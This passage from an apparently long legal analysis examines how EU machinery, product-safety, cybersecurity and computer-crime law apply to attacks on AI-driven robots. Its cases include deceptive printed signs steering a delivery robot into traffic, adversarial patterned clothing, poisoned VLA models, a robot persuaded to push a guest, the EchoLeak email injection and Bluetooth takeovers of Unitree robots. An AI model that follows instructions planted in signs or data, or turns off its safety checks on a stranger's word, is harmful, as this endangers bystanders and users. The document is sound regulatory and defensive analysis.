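where λ is the failure rate, T is the operating time, n is the number of attempts and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For one robot over one year, this is at most 0.002 + 0.8n. A single attempt adds 400 times as much as a whole year of random faults, and two independent attempts have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks would matter less than the faults only if each robot faced fewer than one attempt in 400 years. A manufacturer can measure λ and, with some effort, estimate p. It can't measure n, because that depends on what other people decide to do.

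Duplicate parts also help less against a deliberate attack. If two cameras each independently miss a person once in 1,000 times, both will miss the same person once in a million times. But if both cameras run the same learned model, a pattern that fools one will probably fool the other. A laser scanner would be a better second channel because it doesn't need to recognise a person.

Besides estimating failure rates, safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in the design or software and recur whenever the same conditions do. If a particular pattern always fools a camera, that is close to a systematic failure. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard for sensors that protect people, emphasizes "systematic capability", which is roughly how well the development process has kept such mistakes out. This makes it the most relevant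 standard for the patterned vest. However, ordinary testing concentrates on conditions the developers expect, while an attacker looks for conditions nobody foresaw. VTT's definition of a performance level likewise refers to a safety function's performance "under foreseeable conditions".

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Member states can't block the later resale of a robot that a manufacturer lawfully put on the market under the old directive before that date. An amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under it, the Commission must add requirements for AI by August 2028, but the amendments set out in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* don't change the provisions below.

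Most robots count as machinery because they have a drive system and moving parts joined together for a specific application. The delivery robot does too, unless EU vehicle law already covers it. The Regulation excludes "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks". This exclusion fits a ride much better than a humanoid sold to both theme parks and shops, though the humanoid's supplier might try to claim it.

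Two points in Annex III, the Regulation's list of essential requirements, mention deliberate harm. Point 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", mostly concerns access and tampering, though the Regulation doesn't define corruption. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine's compliance depends on, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

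Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "external influences", intended or unintended, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. These include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that create a hazardous situation.

Other duties in point 1.2.1 apply whatever the cause. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". These duties may be more useful for embodied AI than the words about malice, because an authority can rely on them without showing that anybody meant harm. Point 1.2.1 also prohibits changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to hazardous situations. The robot dog that switched off its obstacle avoidance when Robey and colleagues told it to would probably not meet that requirement.

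Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy must meet further requirements. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The control systems must also record data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must also include hazards it can foresee from how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve after sale.

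Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. This allowance doesn't excuse a manufacturer who relied on a vision model alone. No known defence makes such a model immune to printed patterns, but the state of the art also includes laser scanners and limits on force.

If a robot meets all the requirements but still presents a risk to people, the national authority must require the company to remove the risk, or to withdraw or recall the robot. For example, if an authority learned of a sign that sends delivery robots into traffic, it could use this power without first deciding whether the robots broke any requirement.

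### Three easier test cases

The Bluetooth takeover is the clearest case. A stranger connects a device to the humanoid, and the connection leads to a hazardous situation, which point 1.1.9 prohibits. It is also a malicious attempt by a third party under point 1.2.1. The manufacturer could still argue that the particular flaw was not reasonably foreseeable, but point 1.2.1 refers to foreseeable attempts, and an attempt to get in through a wireless connection is easy to foresee.

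The patterned vest may involve no malicious attempt on the robot. The worker wearing it intends no harm, and the person who designed the pattern may have had surveillance cameras in mind rather than robots. But the pattern is still an external influence, and point 1.2.1 includes unintended ones. The robot's camera was also a protective device, and it neither remained effective nor gave a stop command. So even though nobody broke into anything, the Regulation covers this case fairly well.

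Point 1.1.9 requires protection of software against corruption, but the poisoned model was already corrupt when the company downloaded it. A log of changes to the robot's software would contain nothing unusual. The company could argue that it protected the model properly from the day it arrived, but that defence is weak because the software in the finished robot was still corrupt, and errors in its control logic led to a broken wrist. The Regulation also counts a company as a manufacturer if it builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use. If the small company built the packing robot for its own bench, it has all of a manufacturer's duties, even if it never thought of itself as one.

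Point 1.1.9 requires protection against corruption only for software and data that are critical for compliance. If a separate circuit limits the arm's speed and force enough to prevent injury, the VLA that plans the movements may not be critical. This gives manufacturers a reason to put the protection against injury outside the model.

### Is a printed sign a malicious attempt on the control system?

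On a broad reading of point 1.2.1, the sign counts as a malicious attempt. The provision doesn't mention networks, software access or intrusion, and a third party put up the sign, meant harm by it and produced a hazardous situation. The language model that interprets the street scene helps steer the machine, so it is part of the control system, and a sign in front of the camera influences it from outside. Even if "malicious attempts" had a narrower meaning, the general words "external influences" would still cover the sign, including one that someone put up as a joke.

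Supporters of a narrow reading can cite the surrounding text. The provision requires control systems to "withstand" operating stresses and external influences, which engineers usually take to mean things like heat, vibration and electrical interference. These make a control system malfunction, whereas the delivery robot's software worked as built. The neighbouring point 1.1.9 concerns connections, hardware and software, which suggests that the legislature was thinking of hackers. Under another article, a machine certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, as far as the certificate covers them. That presumption would be odd if point 1.2.1 included a duty about signs on lamp posts.

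The text still better supports the broad reading. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers, so the duty can be wider. The argument that the software worked as built would also apply to a control system that obeys any stranger's forged radio command, and nobody would say that such a system withstood a malicious attempt.

A manufacturer's more promising defence is that the duty applies only where appropriate and only to reasonably foreseeable attempts. A false sign might have seemed far-fetched a few years ago, but that has been hard for the maker of a sign-reading robot to argue since Burbano and colleagues published their experiments in 2025. It is still unclear how much the robot must withstand. A driver sent the wrong way by a convincing fake diversion sign hasn't necessarily been careless, but a careful driver looks for traffic before following a sign into the road. At a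 minimum, the delivery robot should check for a cyclist with sensors that don't depend on the sign's text, and stop if one is coming. It could still end up on the wrong street, but it would be much less likely to hurt someone.

The requirement to stay within a "defined task and movement space" adds little here, even if the robot counts as self-evolving. A delivery robot has to cross roads, so it is still within that space when the sign makes it cross at the wrong time.

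No court has decided which reading is correct, because the Regulation does not yet apply. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, manufacturers will probably follow the technical standards, which favour the narrow reading.

### When a notified body must examine the robot

Most manufacturers assess their own machinery, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components that use it to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. For the machinery, the notified body examines only those systems.

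The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover any behaviour that comes from machine learning, since training is a process in which behaviour evolves, or only behaviour that continues to change after sale. The passage about assessing the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle supports the narrower meaning. But the purpose of the rule supports the wider one, because a fixed neural network is about as hard for an inspector to analyse as one that is still learning.

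For the camera in the patterned-vest case, the outcome also depends on who sells it, because the Regulation's definition of a safety component includes only parts placed on the market independently. Separately sold devices that detect people are on a separate list, and their manufacturer may do the assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. The results below assume that the Regulation uses the narrower meaning of self-evolving.

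| How the robot maker gets the camera | The model keeps learning after sale | The model is fixed at sale |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it as a separate safety component | A notified body must assess the camera | The camera's maker may assess it alone only if suitable harmonised standards exist and it follows them |
| Builds it into the robot | A notified body must assess the camera system | The robot's maker assesses it alone, unless the robot belongs to another listed category |

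Under the wider meaning, a notified body would have to assess the camera in all four situations. It's hard to see a safety reason for the bottom right cell, since a worker is no safer when the robot maker has trained the vision model in-house.

Both machine-learning categories also cover only systems that ensure a safety function. A VLA that only chooses the packing robot's movements doesn't do this, so the poisoned model would normally reach the factory without outside examination. The same is true of the language model that read the printed sign. The home robot's refusal training is harder to classify, because the Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a manufacturer relied on refusals to justify a low risk rating, it would be hard to deny that they were a safety function. The manufacturer could avoid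 that classification by not relying on refusals, but it would then need some other protection.

The Commission can add categories by delegated act. One ground for compulsory assessment is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies, and VLAs fit this description well. However, the category must also present a serious inherent risk, and the evidence the Commission has to consider consists largely of past accidents, near misses and market surveillance data. Attacks that researchers have shown in a laboratory do not appear in accident statistics. The Commission must also consider other relevant information, so it could use the research.

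### What the standards ask about security

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery, such as an arm that has no particular job yet, and Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it. ISO published the current edition of Part 2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, in February 2025. The revision spells out functional-safety requirements in more detail, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports, and treats cybersecurity as part of safety planning. Planning for cybersecurity would help mainly against an intruder who reaches a robot's controller.

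ISO 13482:2014 is still the edition in force for service robots, such as the humanoid in the shopping centre. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is still a final draft, which ISO registered for formal approval in July 2025. The draft covers personal and professional robots but not industrial or medical ones. Its published abstract deals with hazards, physical contact with people and functional safety, and doesn't mention attacks.

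A separate project, ISO 25785-1, was still being drafted in 2025 and concerns industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as legged humanoids. For these robots, stopping may itself be dangerous. An adversarial input that triggers the protective stop is a nuisance on a wheeled robot, but it could make a humanoid at the top of a staircase fall. The standard would therefore need to consider false alarms as a possible method of attack.

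IEC TS 63074 is a technical specification about protecting safety-related control systems. Its scope, as given in BSI's *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related control systems*, focuses on intentional malicious actions and uses a threat model, a description of who might attack and how. It excludes rewired hardware, swapped components, physical bypasses of the control system and security threats that don't affect safety. Those exclusions don't rule out a sign or a patterned vest, since neither involves rewiring, but the published scope doesn't mention what the sensors detect.

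EN 50742 is the standard most likely to affect EU law. CENELEC is writing it at the Commission's request. According to CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), it is meant to address point 1.1.9 and two parts of point 1.2.1, including the part on malicious attempts. The public consultation closed on 27 February 2026. By 5 October, national standards bodies had the final draft for the last vote, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software.

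Under the draft, the manufacturer first identifies the software, data and interfaces that affect safety. It then rates how exposed the machine is, how capable a potential attacker is and how much time the attacker would have. It uses these ratings to assign each safety function a level from SRSL0, for isolated networks, to SRSL3, where a successful attack is highly likely. A manufacturer that already uses IEC 62443, the main series of standards on industrial cybersecurity, can follow that instead. The method is meant to estimate p in the formula above, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and does little to predict n.

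IBF Solutions describes protective measures such as closing unused ports, authenticating users, signing data that moves between components, and secure boot, which lets the machine start only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. These measures work well against the Bluetooth takeover, but they don't protect against the poisoned model, because the company would have signed that model itself. They also don't stop the printed sign attack, because the camera sends a genuine, unaltered image of the sign. Neither of the draft's worked examples, a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, includes anything like a VLA.

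The published scopes of these standards don't mention tests with adversarial inputs, and neither does the table of contents of the December 2025 draft of EN 50742. A later clause could still require such tests, but a central requirement would probably show up in these summaries. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found a similar imbalance in research, with most studies dealing with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

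Such a test could use an existing definition of danger. Huang and colleagues took theirs from ISO/TS 15066 and sorted violations by severity. Their attack succeeded in 52% of critical cases, such as a blade coming too close to a person; 67% of dangerous cases, which involved excessive speed; and 50% of risky cases, which involved forbidden collisions. Those results assume a very well-equipped attacker, so they are little guide to what a stranger with a poster could do. But a standards committee could require a robot to stay within the same limits while testers show it signs and patterns.

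The committee would find it harder to decide which attacks to include. If the standard listed fixed patterns, manufacturers could train their models to resist only those. If it required testers to search for new patterns against each robot, the results would depend on the testers' skill and budget, and two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same machine. Security testers already accept this variation, but machine safety engineers are used to tests that anyone can repeat.

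ISO/TS 15066 also suggests a way to rely less on such tests. It describes four ways for people and robots to work together. Two of them, stopping when someone enters the area and adjusting speed to a person's distance, require the robot to detect the person. A third limits the force of contact through soft surfaces and the robot's controls, so it still gives some protection when detection fails. In the patterned-vest case, a force-limited arm would still hit the worker but should not injure him badly. Limiting force doesn't work against every attack, because a gentle push is enough to send the home robot's guest down a step and a knife can cut with little force.

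If the Commission cites EN 50742 in the Official Journal for the Regulation's whole provision on malicious attempts, the maker of the delivery robot could meet the standard without testing any signs and still claim a presumption that its robot withstands malicious attempts of every kind. An authority could reply that the presumption covers only what the standard covers, but it would then have to argue about the meaning of a technical document written by the industry's own experts. The Commission could prevent this by citing the standard with an express restriction.

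ISO's robot standards face a different obstacle. ISO and IEC have sued over the free publication of harmonised standards, and IBF Solutions reports that the case is keeping their standards from being listed in the Official Journal. Without that listing, meeting a standard does not create a presumption of compliance.

### Home robots

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi, if they fall under the EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is debatable whether a humanoid that folds laundry and carries shopping is a household appliance. If it is, the provision on malicious attempts doesn't apply to it, but the same robot would have to comply if the manufacturer sold it to a hotel.

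The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products where more specific EU safety law leaves a gap. It has applied since 13 December 2024 (AREA, 2026) and requires companies to sell only safe products. The factors for judging safety include any ability to learn and, where the product needs it, protection against malicious third parties. The owner in the case of the persuaded home robot is not a third party, so the general duty to sell only safe products matters more. A robot that shoves a guest down a step because someone told it this was a film scene is hard to call safe. But the regulation sets no technical requirements for such a robot and doesn't require a notified body to examine it before sale, so an authority would probably learn of the problem only after someone reported it.

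## What cybersecurity law means by a vulnerability

Cybersecurity law starts from vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit, whereas machine safety law starts from hazards. A typical vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its settings that a researcher finds and the manufacturer fixes with an update. Researchers have found many such mistakes in robots. It is much less clear whether a robot has a vulnerability if its model follows instructions on a stranger's poster, and some of a manufacturer's duties under EU cybersecurity law depend on the answer.

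### Flaws in robots already on sale

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they called UniPwn in two robot dogs and two humanoids, including the G1, from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. These robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could hide commands in those settings and the robot would run them as "root", with full control of its computer. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the researchers warned an infected robot could find and take over others in Bluetooth range by itself. Unitree said most fixes were complete, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*.

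Almost a year later, Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, another Bluetooth takeover. It targeted the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that a stranger nearby could begin the setup process without pairing but needed a secret key to continue. Unitree's cloud service gave any account holder the key to any robot without checking ownership. A mistake in the Wi-Fi setup then gave the attacker root access to the computer that runs the motors, camera and speakers. According to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, Laflamme also found a route over the local network that needed no login.

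Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, as Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports, but tested the spread from robot to robot on only two, in one room. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before he published. An attacker now needs an account tied to that particular robot or a key obtained earlier. The mistakes in the robot's own software took longer to fix. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

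The main flaw in Shark's robot vacuums was in the cloud. Each vacuum identified itself to Amazon's servers with a digital certificate, but a certificate taken from one vacuum could also be used to send commands to others in the same server region. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On some models he could also reach the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices answered a probe. He didn't break into those devices. He had told the manufacturer, SharkNinja, about the flaw on 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware. SharkNinja fixed it on the servers on 20 July, so owners had nothing to install.

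INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws in a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop. An attacker could also join the operator's session unnoticed, or disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. The advisory gives no details of the tests and, as of 27 July 2026, listed no known fix.

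A demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, is harder to classify. According to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, it indicated that attackers could hijack robots by voice commands or short-range wireless and spread the attack to nearby robots, even ones not in use. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, mentions no fix and doesn't explain what the voice commands did. The attack was an intrusion if they triggered a programming mistake, but closer to a jailbreak if they caused the robot's language model to give attackers control. In the second case, there may have been no programming mistake to correct.

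The software that runs learned models can also have ordinary flaws. LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, accepted data from the network without checking who sent it, in a format that can carry executable code. An intruder could therefore take over the machine that sends movement commands to a robot's joints without deceiving a model. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) reports that the developers had written a fix but that no stable release included it by early June.

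Almost all of this is research, but Recorded Future mentions one real attack, in which a remote hacker made Ecovacs robot vacuums broadcast obscenities and racial slurs.

### What the robot vulnerability database counts

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, released an open database. It lists weaknesses that people have already made public, both in robots and drones themselves and in the AI software they depend on. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the figures from the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

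| What the group counted | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Robot records attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records that could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

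Only 8 of the 1,134 weaknesses required an attacker to touch the hardware. For AI software, 90% of weaknesses had a confirmed fix, a far higher share than for robots. Some of the robot flaws without a confirmed fix may have an unverified one, as UniBLEed did for a long time.

The group stresses that the figure for physical safety is its own analysis and does not describe proven attacks. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and the description of the group's Robotic Hacking Village on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names VicOne's researchers as the organisers. VicOne sells protection for robots, so an independent check of the 31.8% would be useful. The other counts are easier to verify because the underlying disclosures are public.

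The percentages also depend on what people look for and report. Someone who finds an open control page knows where to report it and gets a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a disclosed flaw. But people may not think of a robot following instructions on a poster as the same kind of discovery. The database is therefore a poor guide to how common deceivable models are.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

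The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The manufacturer's own cloud processing counts as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Nearly every robot on sale would qualify, including home robots that the Machinery Regulation may not cover because they count as household appliances.

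The Act excludes cars and medical devices that have their own EU rules, certified aviation products, certain marine equipment, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and products that a company develops or modifies exclusively for defence or national security. A version of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot built only for an army would therefore be exempt, but one that the company also sells to private security firms probably wouldn't be.

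The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in such a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, and actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, including risks to users' health and safety, and design the product accordingly. They must sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. The product must block unauthorised access and protect its data, commands and programs from manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. Manufacturers must also take care that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security. The Act prescribes stricter assessment for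 some products, such as firewalls and smart door locks, but not for robots as such, so most robot makers will assess their own compliance.

After sale, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people will normally use the product for less time. The period should be longer for an industrial robot that runs for more than five years. Security updates must normally be free, and the manufacturer must distribute them securely. Secure distribution is important because an attacker who can forge an update doesn't need another way in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates, and so might be able to alter an update that the robot would still accept. Nobody had publicly documented a way to do this when the record was published. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and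 Base Station (Update A)*, a US government advisory, warns that flaws in several Ecovacs models could let an attacker send them malicious updates.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents have a similar procedure. An attack like the one on the Ecovacs vacuums would trigger the duty to report active exploitation, but research on one's own robots doesn't, because the researcher isn't a malicious actor.

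The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty also covers products sold before then, but the design and update duties cover those products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Unitree must therefore report active exploitation of a G1 it sold in the EU in 2026, but the Act doesn't require it to provide five years of updates for that robot.

### Security rules for radio equipment

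Robots sold before December 2027 already have to meet some security requirements. Most have Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so they count as radio equipment under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. Since 1 August 2025, a delegated regulation has applied three of the Directive's security requirements to certain products, mainly ones that connect to the internet. These products must not harm networks or misuse network resources. Those that process personal data must protect it, and those that transfer money must guard against fraud.

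The harmonised standard EN 18031 has one part for each requirement and covers areas such as access control, authentication, updates and cryptographic keys. It should prevent mistakes such as a wireless setup process that accepts strangers. The Directive is less suited to the Shark flaw, because it regulates the equipment and the fault was in permissions on a server. The Cyber Resilience Act can cover that server as part of the product.

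When the Commission cited EN 18031 in the Official Journal in January 2025, it added restrictions. For example, a product that lets its user choose not to set a password isn't presumed to comply by meeting the relevant clauses. These restrictions are a precedent for citing the machine security standard EN 50742 with a warning that it doesn't cover deceptive signs.

The Directive's three security requirements protect networks, privacy and money. A robot could hit someone because of an adversarial poster without violating any of them. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements include all three, and according to its preamble, the Commission is expected to repeal or amend the delegated regulation to avoid regulating the same products twice.

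### Is a deceivable model a vulnerability?

Suppose a tester finds that a particular delivery robot will cross a road without checking for traffic whenever it reads a printed instruction to cross. The argument that this is a vulnerability under the Act has three premises: the tendency is a weakness of the product, an attacker can exploit it, and the manufacturer can handle it as the Act requires.

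The first premise fits the wording of the Act. The model is part of the product, and obeying a stranger's text is a "susceptibility" in the ordinary sense. Older security definitions are narrower. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), which describes an earlier database, defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that someone can use directly to gain access. The delivery robot has no vulnerability by that definition, because its code contains no mistake and nobody gains access to anything. But the Act's definition mentions neither mistakes nor access, which its drafters could easily have included.

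In practice, the term is also now used more broadly than the older definition allows. VicOne, which can assign CVE numbers, accepts reports on systems including "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic" under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In 2025, Microsoft gave a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw that let instructions hidden in an email make its Copilot assistant leak a user's data. The AI Act calls adversarial examples "AI specific vulnerabilities", and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act refers to the AI Act for high-risk systems.

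The Act regulates products, which answers a more serious objection, that deceivability is a limit of current technology and not a weakness of any one product. Two robots with the same vision model can differ a lot. One might cross the road as soon as it reads the sign, while the other first checks for traffic with radar. The first robot has a weakness that its competitor's design avoids.

The second premise requires the sign to be a "cyber threat". The Act takes this term from an earlier EU law, which defines it as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems, their users or other people. A robot that processes data is such a system, so putting up the sign seems to qualify. But throwing a blanket over the robot or pushing it into a canal would also qualify, and hardly anyone would call those cyber threats. The most sensible limit is probably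 that the attack must work through the way the product processes information. That would include the sign but exclude pushing the robot into a canal. The blanket is a borderline case because it deprives the robot of information.

A narrower reading would rely on the Act's definition of an incident, an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The camera's image of the sign is authentic and unaltered, so the data haven't been compromised in any obvious way. But the delivery service has been compromised if any passer-by can redirect deliveries with a printed sign.

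There is good evidence, including the experiments by Burbano and colleagues, that signs can change what models decide. But a vulnerability is exploitable in the Act's sense only if the attack works under practical conditions. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a VicOne demonstration in Taiwan that came closer to this, because it used a moving robot. The robot dog ran a VLA trained to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When researchers put a flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its paws and punched. Because the model had been trained to fight on cue, the demonstration is little evidence of how often a flyer would work on a robot bought in a shop. A tester would have to try signs on the delivery robot itself, on a street or in similar conditions.

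The third premise is the hardest to defend. Manufacturers must address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay, "including by providing security updates". This requirement suits a flaw like the one in PolyScope 5, the software for Universal Robots' factory arms. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports that an attacker on the network could run commands on the controller without logging in. Installing version 5.25.1 stops that attack.

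Retraining a model to ignore one sign doesn't have the same effect, because the attacker can look for another. Even good defences leave some attacks that work. With the detector designed by Wang and colleagues, an attacked robot arm still failed in 4 of 20 trials. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

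1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The defence might be enough in a factory that keeps strangers out, but it might not be on a public pavement, where anyone can come back and try again.

Still, a flaw that no patch removes can be a vulnerability. In 2019, a researcher disclosed checkm8, a flaw in read-only memory that Apple could not correct with an update on iPhones it had already sold. Security experts called it a vulnerability, and the Act's definition doesn't require a remedy to exist. The third premise therefore affects only what the manufacturer must do about the vulnerability, not whether the sign exploits one.

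A manufacturer can also address the problem without retraining the model. An update can lower the robot's speed near traffic or, if the robot already has a suitable sensor, make it check for traffic independently before it crosses. The model would still be as easy to fool, but the sign would no longer cause the robot to pull out in front of a cyclist.

This reading should require a specific weakness in a particular product, such as a robot that enters traffic when a sign tells it to. A tester can check whether the manufacturer has corrected that weakness. If the general fact that learned models can be deceived were enough, opponents could object that the Act would ban every robot with a VLA, because it prohibits the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The legislature surely didn't intend that. The prohibition also depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and on whether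 an attacker could use the weakness effectively in practice, so a robot with good independent protection could still be sold.

On this reading, the Act covers some deceptions but not others, which fits its text better than treating all or none of them as vulnerabilities. Courts haven't decided the point, however, and a manufacturer that prefers the narrow definition faces little risk in using it until an authority or a standard adopts a broader one.

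### Is tricking a robot hacking?

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by Ryan Calo and four co-authors from law, computer security and machine learning, argues that a US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, leaves unclear whether deceiving a model counts as hacking. An example is altering a stop sign to fool a driverless car. A broad reading of the Act could expose researchers to prosecution, while a narrow one could weaken the pressure on companies to make their systems hard to fool.

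One of the main offences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Under that test, it is hard to treat a deceptive sign as unauthorised access, because a delivery robot's camera takes in everything on the street and there is no gate. The person who puts up the sign also obtains no information from the robot, as the offence requires.

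The statute has another offence that doesn't require access. It covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of a system. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union had flooded a company with calls and emails. The appeals court rejected the claim of unauthorised access because the company's phone and email systems were open to the public, but it let the claim about transmission and damage go ahead. By analogy, anyone may appear in front of a robot's camera, but deliberately making the robot malfunction that way might still be a crime. Courts don't appear to have ruled on whether light reflected from a paper sign of this kind is a "transmission".

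Later work has dealt mainly with the risk to researchers. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues found that some attacks on models could be illegal under one court's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and legal under another's. They argued that a narrow reading would benefit security and correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would adopt one in *Van Buren*. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the statute.

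European law draws a similar distinction. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish illegal access where the intruder infringes a security measure. Someone who reached a control page with no login might argue that there was no measure to infringe. A separate offence covers seriously hindering a system by "inputting computer data", among other methods. A prosecutor could argue that a sign written for a robot to read is such data, although the person who put it up only taped paper to a post and the robot's camera produced the data. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits the sign better because it covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer by someone who knows the act is unauthorised and intends to impair the computer's operation, or is reckless about doing so.

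Which offence applies may not matter much when someone gets hurt, because ordinary criminal law already punishes people who injure others deliberately or recklessly. It matters more for researchers, pranksters and people who wear patterned clothes to avoid surveillance. Product law can require manufacturers to make robots resist deceptive signs even if putting up such a sign isn't a computer crime.

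### The five test cases under cybersecurity law

The Bluetooth takeover fits every definition. The stranger exploits a programming mistake, gains access without permission and commits a computer crime. Once the humanoid's maker has reliable evidence of the attack, it must send the early warning within 24 hours. It must also fix the flaw if it sold the robot after 11 December 2027.

Under the reading defended above, the robot in the printed-sign case has a vulnerability if the weakness is specific and the sign works in practice. The reporting duty would then apply too, because a malicious actor has exploited the weakness without the owner's permission. A manufacturer that reads the Act narrowly wouldn't report the attack, and other makers of sign-reading robots would learn about it from news coverage.

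The patterned vest works because of a similar weakness. The camera is probably a product with digital elements, since it sends data to the robot. But there may be no malicious actor, and without one the maker has no duty to report active exploitation and there is almost certainly no computer crime. The maker would still have to deal with the weakness once it knew that ordinary clothing could hide a person from the camera.

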